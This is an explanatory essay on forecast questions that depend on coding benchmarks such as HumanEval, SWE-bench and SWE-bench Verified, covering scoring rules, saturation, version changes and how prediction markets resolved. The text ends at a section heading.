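# Forecast questions on HumanEval and SWE-bench: early resolution, lost benchmarks and what was done about them

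## How a forecast question comes to depend on a coding benchmark

A forecast question is about the future and comes with written rules for deciding its answer. Forecasters record probabilities while the outcome is still open. Later, somebody applies the rules to what happened and declares the answer, a step called resolution. Many questions about artificial intelligence rely on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of automatically graded tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. Programming is well suited to benchmarks because a computer can check a program by running it.

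Benchmark scores are convenient to forecast because people who disagree about what it means for AI to "know how to program" can still agree on whether a system passed 90% of a given set of tasks. But the rules have to name the set in advance, sometimes decades in advance, and coding benchmarks have not stayed useful for long. While questions about HumanEval, SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified were still open, each benchmark's top scores neared the maximum, a newer version appeared, or the sponsor withdrew its support.

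### HumanEval

HumanEval is the simplest of the three. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with Codex, an early OpenAI language model for writing programs. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems. For each, the model receives the opening line of a function (a small, reusable piece of program) and a description of what the function should do. In one of the easy problems, `incr_list`, the function must add 1 to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4], which can be done in a single line of code. The grader then runs the function against unit tests, small checks that compare its output with the right answer. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and a solution has to pass them all. Codex got `incr_list` right in about 90% of its attempts. On a harder problem, which involved scrambling and unscrambling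 text in groups of three letters, it succeeded about once in 200.

A language model can give a different answer each time it tries, so its score depends on how many tries count. Chen and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes the tests, taken as an average over all problems. They drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

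pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that a random selection of k attempts contains no correct one. When k is 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain share of attempts that succeed. This is pass@1, the score when only one attempt per task counts.

The score depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed. If 20 of 200 attempts at a problem are correct, pass@1 for that problem is 10%, while pass@100 is above 99.99%. On HumanEval as a whole, Chen and colleagues reported 28.8% for Codex with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. If a question writer names the benchmark but not the number of attempts, forecasters can disagree over which of two scores some forty points apart should count.

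### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Professional programmers more often change a large body of existing code than write isolated functions from a description. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from such changes. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. They selected changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also altered the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks, now known as full SWE-bench.

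OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example task from SymPy, an algebra library. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The AI system receives this report and the whole repository (the project's files) as it stood before the repair, and has to produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. It does not see the tests. One hidden test checks that `kernS` returns the correct expression for this input. This is called a fail-to-pass test because it failed on the old code and must pass on the new. The grader also runs pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the repair and must still pass, so a patch that stops the crash by breaking something else fails the task. SWE-bench tasks have a median of 51 of these additional tests. The score is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes.

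The repositories average 438,000 lines of code and the human repairs average about 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding the code to change. In Jimenez and colleagues' original experiments, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a keyword search chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human programmer had edited. In forecast questions, "unassisted" scores are those achieved without giving the model these files.

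Some of the tasks were unfair, however. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had complained that an option had no effect. To pass the hidden test, a solution had to issue a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is on its way out) in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system could not read. OpenAI therefore hired 93 software developers to screen a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three of them independently rated each task, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how badly underspecified its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either count. This eliminated 68.3% of the sample and left roughly 540 tasks. OpenAI selected 500 of these, taking as many as it could of the tasks that would need more than an hour's work and choosing the rest at random.

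The result was SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024 with the statement that it "supersedes" the original set. OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 16% on full SWE-bench and 33.2% on the new subset, in each case using the best of several scaffolds (the software that lets a model open files, run commands and edit code). In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that a good scaffold could raise a score by up to 20%, so a score reflects both the model and the scaffold. They also noted that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the Verified tasks within an hour, so a high score is evidence about small, well-described bug fixes rather than software engineering as a whole.

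### Three forms of question, and who decides

Forecast questions on these benchmarks take three forms. In the first, forecasters predict when a system will reach a threshold score. In Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), for example, participants spread their probability over possible dates, and the answer is the day the first system reaches 90%. The question opened in September 2024 and is scheduled to close at the end of 2061.

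Other questions set a date and have forecasters predict the score. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, which referred to 2025, offered ranges such as 75–85% and 85–90% as answers. Its rules exclude pass@k, on the grounds that a working engineer cannot try several fixes against hidden tests and submit the one that passes. They allow scaffolds within a limit on computing cost.

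A yes-or-no question fixes both the score and the deadline. Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* combines about a dozen such questions, each with a different value of X, up to 95. Its creator opened it when the best unassisted score was 1.96%.

The benchmark has to last longer for some forms of question than for others. A yes-or-no or date question can resolve on the day a system crosses the threshold. A question about the best score by December stays open until December, and someone has to keep publishing scores until then.

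Who decides the answer depends on which platform hosts the question. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. Traders buy and sell shares in the possible outcomes, and the price of a share serves as the probability. The creator of each market resolves it, and Manifold tells creators they may use their judgment. Moderators step in when a creator gets the answer blatantly wrong or has disappeared. If the creator is inactive and the rules are unclear, Manifold's moderator guidelines call for three out of three moderators to agree on an interpretation. If they can't agree, they cancel the market.

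On Metaculus, a forecasting platform without trading, participants state probabilities and the site scores them once the answer is known. Only administrators can resolve a question, and the site's guidance for question writers forbids giving that power to the author. According to the same guidance, Metaculus rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. That is plenty of time to read a number off a leaderboard, but hardly enough to judge whether one benchmark is a fair replacement for another.

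The organisers of a survey decide how its questions resolve. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 people to predict the year's developments, including the best score on SWE-bench Verified. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey, wrote in the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he had been "in charge of resolution decisions" and had chosen the scoring method, so he had kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard. The Manifold market on the best score of 2025 copied its question from AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* and named AI Digest as its source, so one decision would settle both the survey question and the market.

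### What can happen to a question

A system may reach the threshold long before forecasters expected. The question is still sound, and the resolver applies its rules. But if the threshold was meant to mark a distant stage of progress, the question provides no information about the years after it resolves.

Saturation follows soon after. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the highest attainable score that it no longer separates systems. The highest attainable score may be below 100%. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 Verified tasks that five leading systems had all failed, judged 14 of the 40 to be faulty, and estimated that between 5% and 10% of the whole set was faulty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review of the AI Digest survey, put the saturation point at around 90% and noted that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least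 one model in Epoch's own runs. On those figures, a question's threshold of 95% may be higher than any system can reach by solving the tasks honestly.

The benchmark may also change version, sometimes with a change in the tasks, as when OpenAI cut SWE-bench down to SWE-bench Verified. Three days after that release, somebody opened a Metaculus question whose title now reads *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), followed by the note "[Edit: Verified version]". GPT-4o scored twice as high on Verified as on the original set, so the edit makes a large difference to the forecast.

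In other cases the tasks stay the same but the test conditions change, which a forecaster cannot tell from the benchmark's name alone. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page for its own measurements, records a major upgrade of scaffold, environment and token limits in February 2026, after which scores rose significantly. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines; OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The maintainers of SWE-bench also caution that results from the first and second major releases of their standard test agent are "not necessarily comparable".

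Finally, people may stop reporting a benchmark or stop trusting it. Turnover is the replacement of one benchmark by another as the one developers report. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* reflects this change by naming a later and harder benchmark from Scale AI, where earlier questions would have named SWE-bench Verified. Saturation is one cause of turnover. Another is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which the company gave up reporting the benchmark, compares contamination to showing students the problems and solutions before a test.

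The people who built these benchmarks knew from the start that models might have trained on the solutions. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises. Jimenez and colleagues drew the SWE-bench tasks from GitHub, but argued that their method could keep supplying tasks newer than any model's training data. They also checked whether models did better on older tasks than on those from 2023, and found little difference for most models. SWE-bench Verified is a static set that never received the newer tasks, and half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier.

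### The possible settlements

When a benchmark has changed or lost its standing, whoever resolves the question has four options. Some questions include a fallback clause, which fixes the choice in advance in case the source or the target disappears or changes.

The resolver can keep the original benchmark and apply the question's rules as written. A score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified then settles a question about reaching that score, even if the benchmark has lost its reputation and most developers have stopped using it. Metaculus resolves questions this way whenever it can.

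For a question about a score at a given date, the resolver can also carry the last value forward. If the final published score dates from February and the question concerns December, the February score becomes the answer. For a question about the best score so far, this gives the same result as keeping the original target, unless somebody still running the old test publishes a higher score in the meantime.

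Successor substitution means resolving a question by a newer benchmark or version instead of the one it named. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench* proposed a switch to Verified to traders while the market was open. Metaculus has a similar default rule. If administrators judge a resolution source to be defunct, obsolete or inadequate, they try to find a "functional equivalent", unless the question rules this out. The rule clearly covers a leaderboard that has gone offline, but it is harder to say whether it covers a benchmark that still exists but is no longer trusted by its sponsor. Metaculus admits that it is often unclear whether a question is meant to track a particular publication or the fact behind it.

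The last option is to annul the question, so that no answer is recorded and no forecast is scored. This happened to a question outside coding in the AI Digest survey, on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category, and the organisers entered "N/A". Metaculus labels a question "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. It scores neither. On Manifold, annulment returns the traders' stakes and reverses profits from earlier sales. Only moderators and staff can annul a market, and Manifold tells creators not to count on it. Even so, at least one creator has promised it, in the fine print of *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*, a market on SWE-bench Verified that is to resolve "Not Applicable" if no system reaches that score by January 2033.

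## HumanEval and forecasts of when AI would write simple programs

HumanEval went from very hard to nearly solved in about three years. In July 2021, most language models could solve few or none of its 164 problems. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model from the year before, one attempt at each problem, it solved none. GPT-J, a freely available model trained partly on GitHub code, solved 11.4%. Codex solved 28.8%, and Codex-S, a variant with extra training on correct stand-alone functions, solved 37.7%.

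In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave HumanEval scores of 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4. It also listed the best result from outside the company, 65.8%, which came from GPT-3.5 combined with CodeT, a technique for choosing among many candidate programs. By these figures, CodeT raised GPT-3.5's score almost to GPT-4's. If a forecast question had asked when AI would reach 60%, the answer would have depended on whether the rules allowed such techniques.

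Scores passed 90% in 2024. A model scoring 90% fails about 16 problems, each a short function worth 0.6 of a percentage point, so the difference between 95% and 97% is about three problems. CodeSOTA's *HumanEval*, an online list of results for 43 models, has a top score of about 99% in 2026 and labels the benchmark saturated. It is unclear when the leading developers stopped reporting HumanEval, and they seem to have made no announcement like OpenAI's about SWE-bench Verified.

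A search found no public forecast question that names HumanEval. The closest dated forecasts are about the skill it measures, writing simple programs, and most come from surveys of AI researchers.

### The Python milestone in the expert surveys

In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do specific tasks, including writing simple programs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full wording. The system must write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", a standard method for putting a list in order. It is "given only" a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists undergoing quicksort. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could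 build a system for it in less than a year, even if none chooses to.

The 2016 respondents gave this a 10% chance within three years, a 50% chance within ten and a 90% chance within twenty, so their median date was 2026. These figures come from *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), a blog post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

Two sources report different medians for the 2022 survey. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, puts it at 2025. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts it at around 2027, and gives 2025 for the 2023 survey. The two 2022 figures probably differ because the answers were averaged differently. Alexander used median answers. Grace and colleagues, whose chart 80,000 Hours reproduces, fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then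 averaged the curves. They also pooled two versions of the question. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing a task, and the other half gave the probability for each of several fixed years. The second version tends to produce later dates.

Both dates were late. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) collected its answers between 12 June and 3 August 2022, about a year after the Codex paper. Alexander counts the Python milestone as achieved in 2021. The Rethink Priorities post also counts it as achieved, but checked only whether each task had been achieved by February 2023. 80,000 Hours writes that AI could "maybe" do it in 2023 and "definitely" by 2024.

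The HumanEval results support the earlier date but don't settle it. HumanEval problems are much like the milestone task, and their descriptions often include a few examples of input and output. In 2021, Codex could reliably write some simple functions, but its average score was still below 30%. HumanEval's tests check only that a function works, while the survey's milestone also required the code to be concise, efficient and readable.

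The words "given only" are also ambiguous. If they cover training data, Codex had far more than a specification and some examples, because the GitHub code it was trained on included examples of quicksort, and the milestone was still unmet. If they cover only what the user supplies when setting the task, Codex qualifies. The second reading fits the rest of the survey better, because the surveyors stated limits on training where they wanted them. Their milestone for Go, for instance, allows the system to train on only as many games as the best human players have played. But a neighbouring milestone requires a system to learn to sort long lists "without being given the form of the solution", so in 2016 the surveyors may well have been thinking of a machine that works out the algorithm for itself. On the second reading, AI had in effect met the Python milestone before the 2022 respondents saw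 it.

Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks in later surveys, including any that AI had already achieved, so that the results would be comparable. Alexander considers whether this confused respondents, who may have assumed that they had misunderstood any achieved task they saw on the list. To check, he looks at five further milestones that his judges ruled ChatGPT had met. ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed. Nobody had achieved these milestones at the time of the survey, so confusion about old tasks can't explain why respondents' median estimates for them ranged from four to ten years.

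Alexander's overall count for 2022 is nine milestones reached earlier than the median and none later. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it appears, because every median was 2024 or later and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no milestone could yet be late. The stronger evidence is that eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of happening. If respondents had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones would be expected to come that early.

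The 2016 panel did better on Python, since 2021 falls between its 10% and 50% dates, which is early but unremarkable. In a 2023 review of the whole 2016 survey, the AI blog Planned Obsolescence also found that language tasks, including programming, had advanced faster than respondents expected, while robotics and game-playing had advanced more slowly.

Unlike a benchmark, a milestone described in words cannot be retired by a sponsor or replaced by a new version. But careful readers date the same achievement anywhere from 2021 to 2024, a range as long as HumanEval's whole useful life. A forecast of 2022 could have been judged slightly late or too early, depending on the judge.

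### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rate

Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered a prediction of how well the model would do on most HumanEval problems. The company used only information from before the training run began, and based the prediction on smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

The method rests on a regularity that OpenAI found among these models:

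−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and pass_rate(C) is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass its tests. The left-hand side is the average negative logarithm of that share over a set of problems P, so a lower value means a better model. OpenAI estimated the positive constants α and k from the small models, then used them to calculate the value for GPT-4's much larger C.

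The three example problems in the Codex paper show how this measure differs from an ordinary score. Codex passed them in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts, an average of 36%. With natural logarithms, the left-hand side of the formula is 2.39, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of only 9% because the hardest problem gets the most weight. If k were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in computation would halve the 2.39 to about 1.2 and raise the typical pass rate to 30%.

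OpenAI left some problems out because a small model that never solves a problem has a measured pass rate of zero, and zero has no logarithm. It used only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest and divided the other 149 into six groups by difficulty, which it judged by the smaller models' results. Grouping also helped because a larger model occasionally does worse than a smaller one on an individual problem, and averaging smooths this out.

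OpenAI published a graph for the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result was very close to the prediction. It reported that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This was a real forecast with a good result, but it did not cover GPT-4's overall HumanEval score of 67.0%, which is pass@1 over all 164 problems, including the 15 that the forecast left out.

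The forecast ran only until the end of one training run, which left little time for problems with the target to arise. OpenAI had built HumanEval, ran the tests itself and knew in advance which model it would test, so it could have checked the prediction even if other companies had stopped using the benchmark or publishing scores. OpenAI also knew roughly how much computation GPT-4 would use. Someone forecasting the date of a given score has to estimate how much computation that score will require and when a developer will be willing to pay for it.

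A short horizon makes it less likely that a benchmark will be lost before the question resolves, but forecasts can still be badly wrong. Planned Obsolescence describes a contest from mid-2021 in which experienced forecasters predicted the best score a year later on MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. They expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The question resolved cleanly, with a best score of 50%.

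### Contest problems and questions without an answer

Some programming forecasts have a much longer horizon. A Metaculus question that opened in 2021, the month before the Codex paper was published, asks when an AI's first attempts will succeed on more than 80% of programming problems at competition level. It is due to close in June 2081. At one stage, its 140 forecasters had a median date of April 2027, with the middle half of their probability between July 2025 and November 2029.

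A similar market on Manifold, *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%*, shows how such a question can get stuck. It concerns CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems that the AI company DeepMind published. Under the 10@k rule, a model may generate any number of candidate programs for each problem but may submit only ten. This is stricter than pass@k with a large k, because the model has to select its best candidates without access to the hidden tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on HumanEval, Codex-S produced at least one correct program in a hundred attempts for 77.5% of the problems, but solved only 44.5% when the researchers submitted just the program to which the model gave the highest average probability.

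The market stays open until 2032, and its possible answers are periods from "Before 2023" to "2032-never". In March 2026 it was still unresolved, and traders' probabilities were 1% for before 2023, 4% for 2023, 12% for 2024 and 36% for 2025. These add up to 53%, so traders thought it more likely than not that a model had reached 90% by the end of 2025. In January 2025, traders in the same market on Manifold had given a 33% chance that this had happened by the end of 2024.

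These prices deserve little weight because only nine people had traded. One commenter said that the market was old and that people did not have it "on their radar". Still, the prices fit a situation in which AI has probably passed the threshold but nobody has published the score that would prove it.

It is unclear whether developers have stopped reporting CodeContests scores. They may have published 10@k scores below 90%, or a qualifying score may exist that nobody has brought to Manifold's attention. A developer could also settle the market without using the 10@k rule, because a model that solves 90% of the problems with its first submission has also solved 90% within ten. A first-submission score of 80% would leave the question open.

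If no qualifying score has appeared by 2032, the natural answer is "2032-never", but that would be false if a model had passed 90% unnoticed in 2025. To find the right period, somebody would have to test old models on the dataset, which is possible only for models that are still available. The market has no option for the case in which nobody measures whether AI has reached 90%.

Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* (2022) is in a similar position. It asked for the best first-try score between 2022 and 2025 on the easiest group of problems in APPS. APPS is another set of programming problems, with 5,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and most require a complete program instead of a single function. The 43 forecasters could enter predictions until September 2025, and the question was due to resolve at the end of that year. In June 2026 its status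 was still "waiting to be resolved". If nobody was still publishing APPS results by the deadline, Metaculus has to choose between using the last known figure and annulling the question.

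## Two markets on the original SWE-bench, and the arrival of SWE-bench Verified

When Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023, it had one version. Two markets on Manifold referred to it only as "SWE-bench". One was the set of yes-or-no questions about unassisted scores by 2028, with thresholds from 4% to 95%. The other was on whether a model would score above 50% in 2024. By the end of that year people were using three versions of the benchmark, and the answer to the 50% question depended on the version.

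### Devin and the lowest thresholds

The ladder's description gave the record at the time, 1.96%, and linked to the leaderboard, but did not specify who had to run the test or whether a partial run would count. Both questions arose in March 2024, when the start-up Cognition presented Devin, an agent for software work (a language model that works through a scaffold over many steps). Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues, seven times the previous record, and that the company had tested it on a random quarter of the tasks.

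Someone, apparently the ladder's creator, objected in the comments on Manifold that the result was misleading because Cognition had used a small subset "which contains only Pull requests". The part about pull requests was mistaken, since every SWE-bench task comes from one, as another trader pointed out by quoting the benchmark's description. The use of a subset was a better objection, and traders argued about it at more length in a companion market, Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?* One thought the result was fair because the benchmark's creators, Jimenez and colleagues, had also used a subset, running GPT-4 on a random quarter of the tasks to save money. The same trader added that an independent check might cost too much for anyone else to attempt, so people who insisted on one "might wait forever".

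In Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin resolved 79 of 570 tasks. With a random sample of that size, its score on all 2,294 tasks would very probably have been between 11.4% and 16.3%. That range is well above the 4% and 8% thresholds, but 16% lies just inside it, so the sample could not have settled whether Devin would reach that threshold. A trader who distrusted the sampling could have counted only the 79 tasks Devin solved, which are 3.4% of the 2,294 and so below even the 4% threshold.

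It was also unclear whether Devin's score was "unassisted". Devin had the whole repository and up to 45 minutes to look for the right files itself, rather than being given them or a selection from a keyword search. Cognition considered this closer to the unassisted setting than the assisted one, but not strictly comparable with either. In a separate experiment, Cognition showed Devin the hidden tests, and it solved 23% of a sample of 100 tasks. Cognition warned against comparing this figure with other SWE-bench results. On the ladder, only the words "without any assistance" ruled out using the 23% figure to settle the 16% threshold.

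Traders seem to have paid little attention to the two categories. Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?* covered only assisted scores, and its description listed the record as 4.8%. Yet in September 2024, its traders gave a 90% chance that the record would reach at least 20% by the end of the year. They presumably expected agents to count, even though agents aren't told which files to edit.

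Before the end of March 2024, the SWE-bench team announced its own agent, SWE-agent, which scored 12.47% on the full set. This passed the lowest thresholds, 4% and 8%, so the dispute about Devin no longer mattered for them.

### Early answers, late resolutions

The ladder's creator had promised to resolve the 4% and 8% thresholds to yes after waiting "a few days" to make sure the result was legitimate. About six months later, around September 2024, a trader was still asking for them to be resolved. Either the creator or a moderator then replied, "I resolved those". The creator's account no longer exists.

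A trader also had to ask for resolution in the companion market. The person who responded happened to be following the market, advised traders to alert the moderators in future, and asked for a link to the evidence. After receiving it, the same person invited traders to post a screenshot whenever more thresholds were ready to resolve. The markets used a leaderboard as their source, but in practice they resolved when a trader with a stake in the answer showed somebody the leaderboard.

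The 4% and 8% thresholds were therefore settled more than three years before the deadline and about half a year after AI had passed them. *swebench-test*, a statistical comparison of systems on full SWE-bench, includes one from June 2024, Factory's Code Droid, that scored 19.3%. The trader who asked for the resolution in September had just bought shares in the 16% threshold. That threshold was still open in April 2025, at a price of 99%, ten months after AI had passed it.

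### What the ladder's prices could tell a reader

On 11 April 2025, the open thresholds on the ladder had these prices:

| At least | 16% | 32% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 99% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 97% | 93% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 95% | 89% |

These prices can't all be correct probabilities. Any system that resolves at least 60% of the tasks also resolves at least 50%, so the 60% threshold can't be more likely to be reached than the 50% threshold. But its price was two percentage points higher, which implies a chance of minus 2% that the best score by 2028 would fall between the two. The prices for 70% and 75% have the same error, as do those for 80% and 85%.

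In a busy market, traders would remove such a gap because it offers a certain profit. Suppose a winning share pays 100. A "yes" share at the 50% threshold cost 95 and a "no" share at the 60% threshold cost 3, or 98 for the pair. The "yes" share pays if the best score reaches 50%, and the "no" share pays if it stays below 60%, so at least one of them pays, and both do if the score ends up in between. The buyer makes at least 2 but may have to wait more than two and a half years, and buying more than a few shares would close the gap. Few people would bother, especially in a market that had been slow to pay out.

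Only 26 people had traded on the ladder. By 19 April, the 95% threshold's price on Manifold had fallen from 89% to 80%, while the other prices had not moved. Total trading had grown by 80 units of play money in those eight days, so the drop may have been one person's small bet and is less informative than it would be in a well-traded market. Differences of a few points between thresholds are no more informative. The prices do show that the people who traded expected very high scores before 2028.

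A 95% chance of solving at least 90% of the full SWE-bench is hard to defend. Nobody seems to have published a score above about 30% on it in 2024, and OpenAI's reviewers had rejected two thirds of the tasks they screened. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had already passed 60%, so traders were probably thinking of Verified, or expected whoever resolved the market to do so. The price of each threshold therefore reflected both a forecast about AI and a guess about how someone would interpret "SWE-bench".

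### The proposal to switch the 50% market

The creator of the 50% market noticed this ambiguity and asked traders how they felt about changing the market "to be SWE-bench Verified explicitly", rather than just editing the title, as somebody had done on Metaculus. The creator explained that a perfect score might not be possible on full SWE-bench.

Under the proposal, the market would stay with the full set if a majority of traders did not want the change, and "to make it fairer, it should be a majority of people voting NO". This could mean that more than half had to vote against the change, so that traders who did not vote would count as accepting it. It could also mean that only traders who had bet on NO would decide, since they stood to lose from an easier test. The word "fairer" suggests the second meaning. No reply from a trader appears below the proposal, so there is no sign that a vote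 took place. Manifold shows that the market resolved NO on 1 January 2025, which is consistent with using the full set and not Verified.

### The same systems on both versions

Several systems have scores on both versions. The figures below for the first four come from *swebench-test* and from *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), which lists submissions to the Verified leaderboard. The figures for Genie, an agent from the London start-up Cosine, come from the company's *Technical Report* and the podcast Latent Space.

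| System | Date in 2024 | Full SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | April | 12.5% | 22.4% |
| SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June | 18.1% | 33.6% |
| Amazon Q Developer Agent | July | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| Honeycomb | August | 22.1% | 40.6% |
| Genie | August | 30.1% | 44% |

The first four scored nearly twice as high on Verified. Genie's increase was smaller, so no fixed factor converts one score into the other. Genie also scored 50.67% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained tasks that the SWE-bench team had released in March 2024. If Lite had counted, the 50% market could have resolved YES in August.

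Genie's 30.1% seems to be the highest score on the full set from 2024, but it never appeared on the official leaderboard. The maintainers had begun to require a record of how a system reached its answers. Cosine did not want to reveal its methods, so it published the finished patches instead for others to check. *Agentic Coding Strides Forward*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the runner-up, Amazon Q, more than ten points behind. The best score on the full set therefore depended on whether a question used the leaderboard or any public evidence as its source, although both gave the same answer for a threshold of 50%.

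On Verified, AI passed 50% in autumn 2024. In October, Anthropic reported 49% for its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said no model had yet exceeded 50%. *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024) announced 53% with the same model on 1 November. The blog post *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) compared the two systems and found their prompts and tools almost identical, but OpenHands solved 60 tasks that Anthropic's system did not, and Anthropic's solved 40 that OpenHands did not. Wang commented that running the same code on the same problems usually gives different results each time. A score one point above or below 50% would therefore have been weak evidence about the model's ability, but scores kept rising. By December, submissions to the Verified leaderboard had reached 55.4%, and Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* gives the last known score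 of 2024 as about 62.2%.

The answer would probably still have been NO if someone had run the system with 62.2% on the full set. It had solved about 311 of the 500 Verified tasks. To pass 50% of 2,294 it would have needed at least 1,148, so it would have had to solve 837 of the other 1,794 tasks, or 47%. By the same arithmetic, Genie had solved about 26% of those tasks in August and Honeycomb about 17%. A jump to 47% in four months was possible but unlikely.

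### Keeping the wording or switching

The case for switching rests mainly on the faults in the original tasks. OpenAI's reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they screened for tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. Five months earlier, Cognition had found a task whose hidden test required an error message in wording that Devin had no way of knowing. If every task that OpenAI filtered out had been impossible, the highest attainable score on the full set would have been about 32%, too low for anyone to win a bet on 50%. OpenAI's filter was strict and, by the company's own account, probably overzealous, so the real limit was higher, but nobody knew by how much.

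The tasks in Verified were also easier on the whole. About 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of those in Verified. OpenAI found that scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that removing faulty tasks accounts for part of the increase. It accepted that the easier mix might account for another part. Both changes made a threshold of 50% easier to reach on Verified than on the original.

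Another argument for switching is that people were losing interest in the full set. Neubig and Wang's announcement led with scores on Verified and Lite, and *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) treats those two as the main leaderboards. A question tied to the full set might resolve NO merely because developers had stopped running it. This risk is especially high for Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*. Its background section describes the benchmark as having 2,294 tasks, the size of the full set, and its rules require a result published by OpenAI, which had declared that set superseded. Traders still gave it a 65% chance of resolving YES in July 2025.

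One argument against switching is that traders had bet their play money on a harder test than Verified. Switching would have turned a losing bet on YES into a winning one with no change in what AI could do. A vote doesn't solve this problem, since most traders can work out which version pays them. Letting those who had bet on NO decide would at least have protected the people who stood to lose from the switch. The original benchmark also hadn't disappeared, as the SWE-bench website still listed it beside Verified in November 2026.

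Keeping the wording was the better choice for a market that ended in 2024. The full set still existed, the answer on it was reasonably clear, and anyone interested in Verified could open a new market. The ladder is a harder case because it runs until 2028. Its upper thresholds may go unmet on the full set because nobody tries to reach them, even though AI has passed them all on Verified. Vals AI, a company that tests models, had Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on Verified in September 2026.

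One could find out without changing the question by running a current system on the original 2,294 tasks. Vals AI's run cost $1.29 per task, so the full set would cost roughly $3,000 if the other tasks cost about the same.

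## Questions on the best SWE-bench Verified score of 2025

Few developers still ran the full SWE-bench by the end of 2024, but SWE-bench Verified stayed in general use throughout 2025. The benchmark was therefore still in use when questions about that year's best Verified score reached their resolution dates. Resolvers still had to decide which scores to accept, because one model can have several, depending on how many attempts it makes at each task and how the counted attempt is chosen.

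### The survey's forecast and the result

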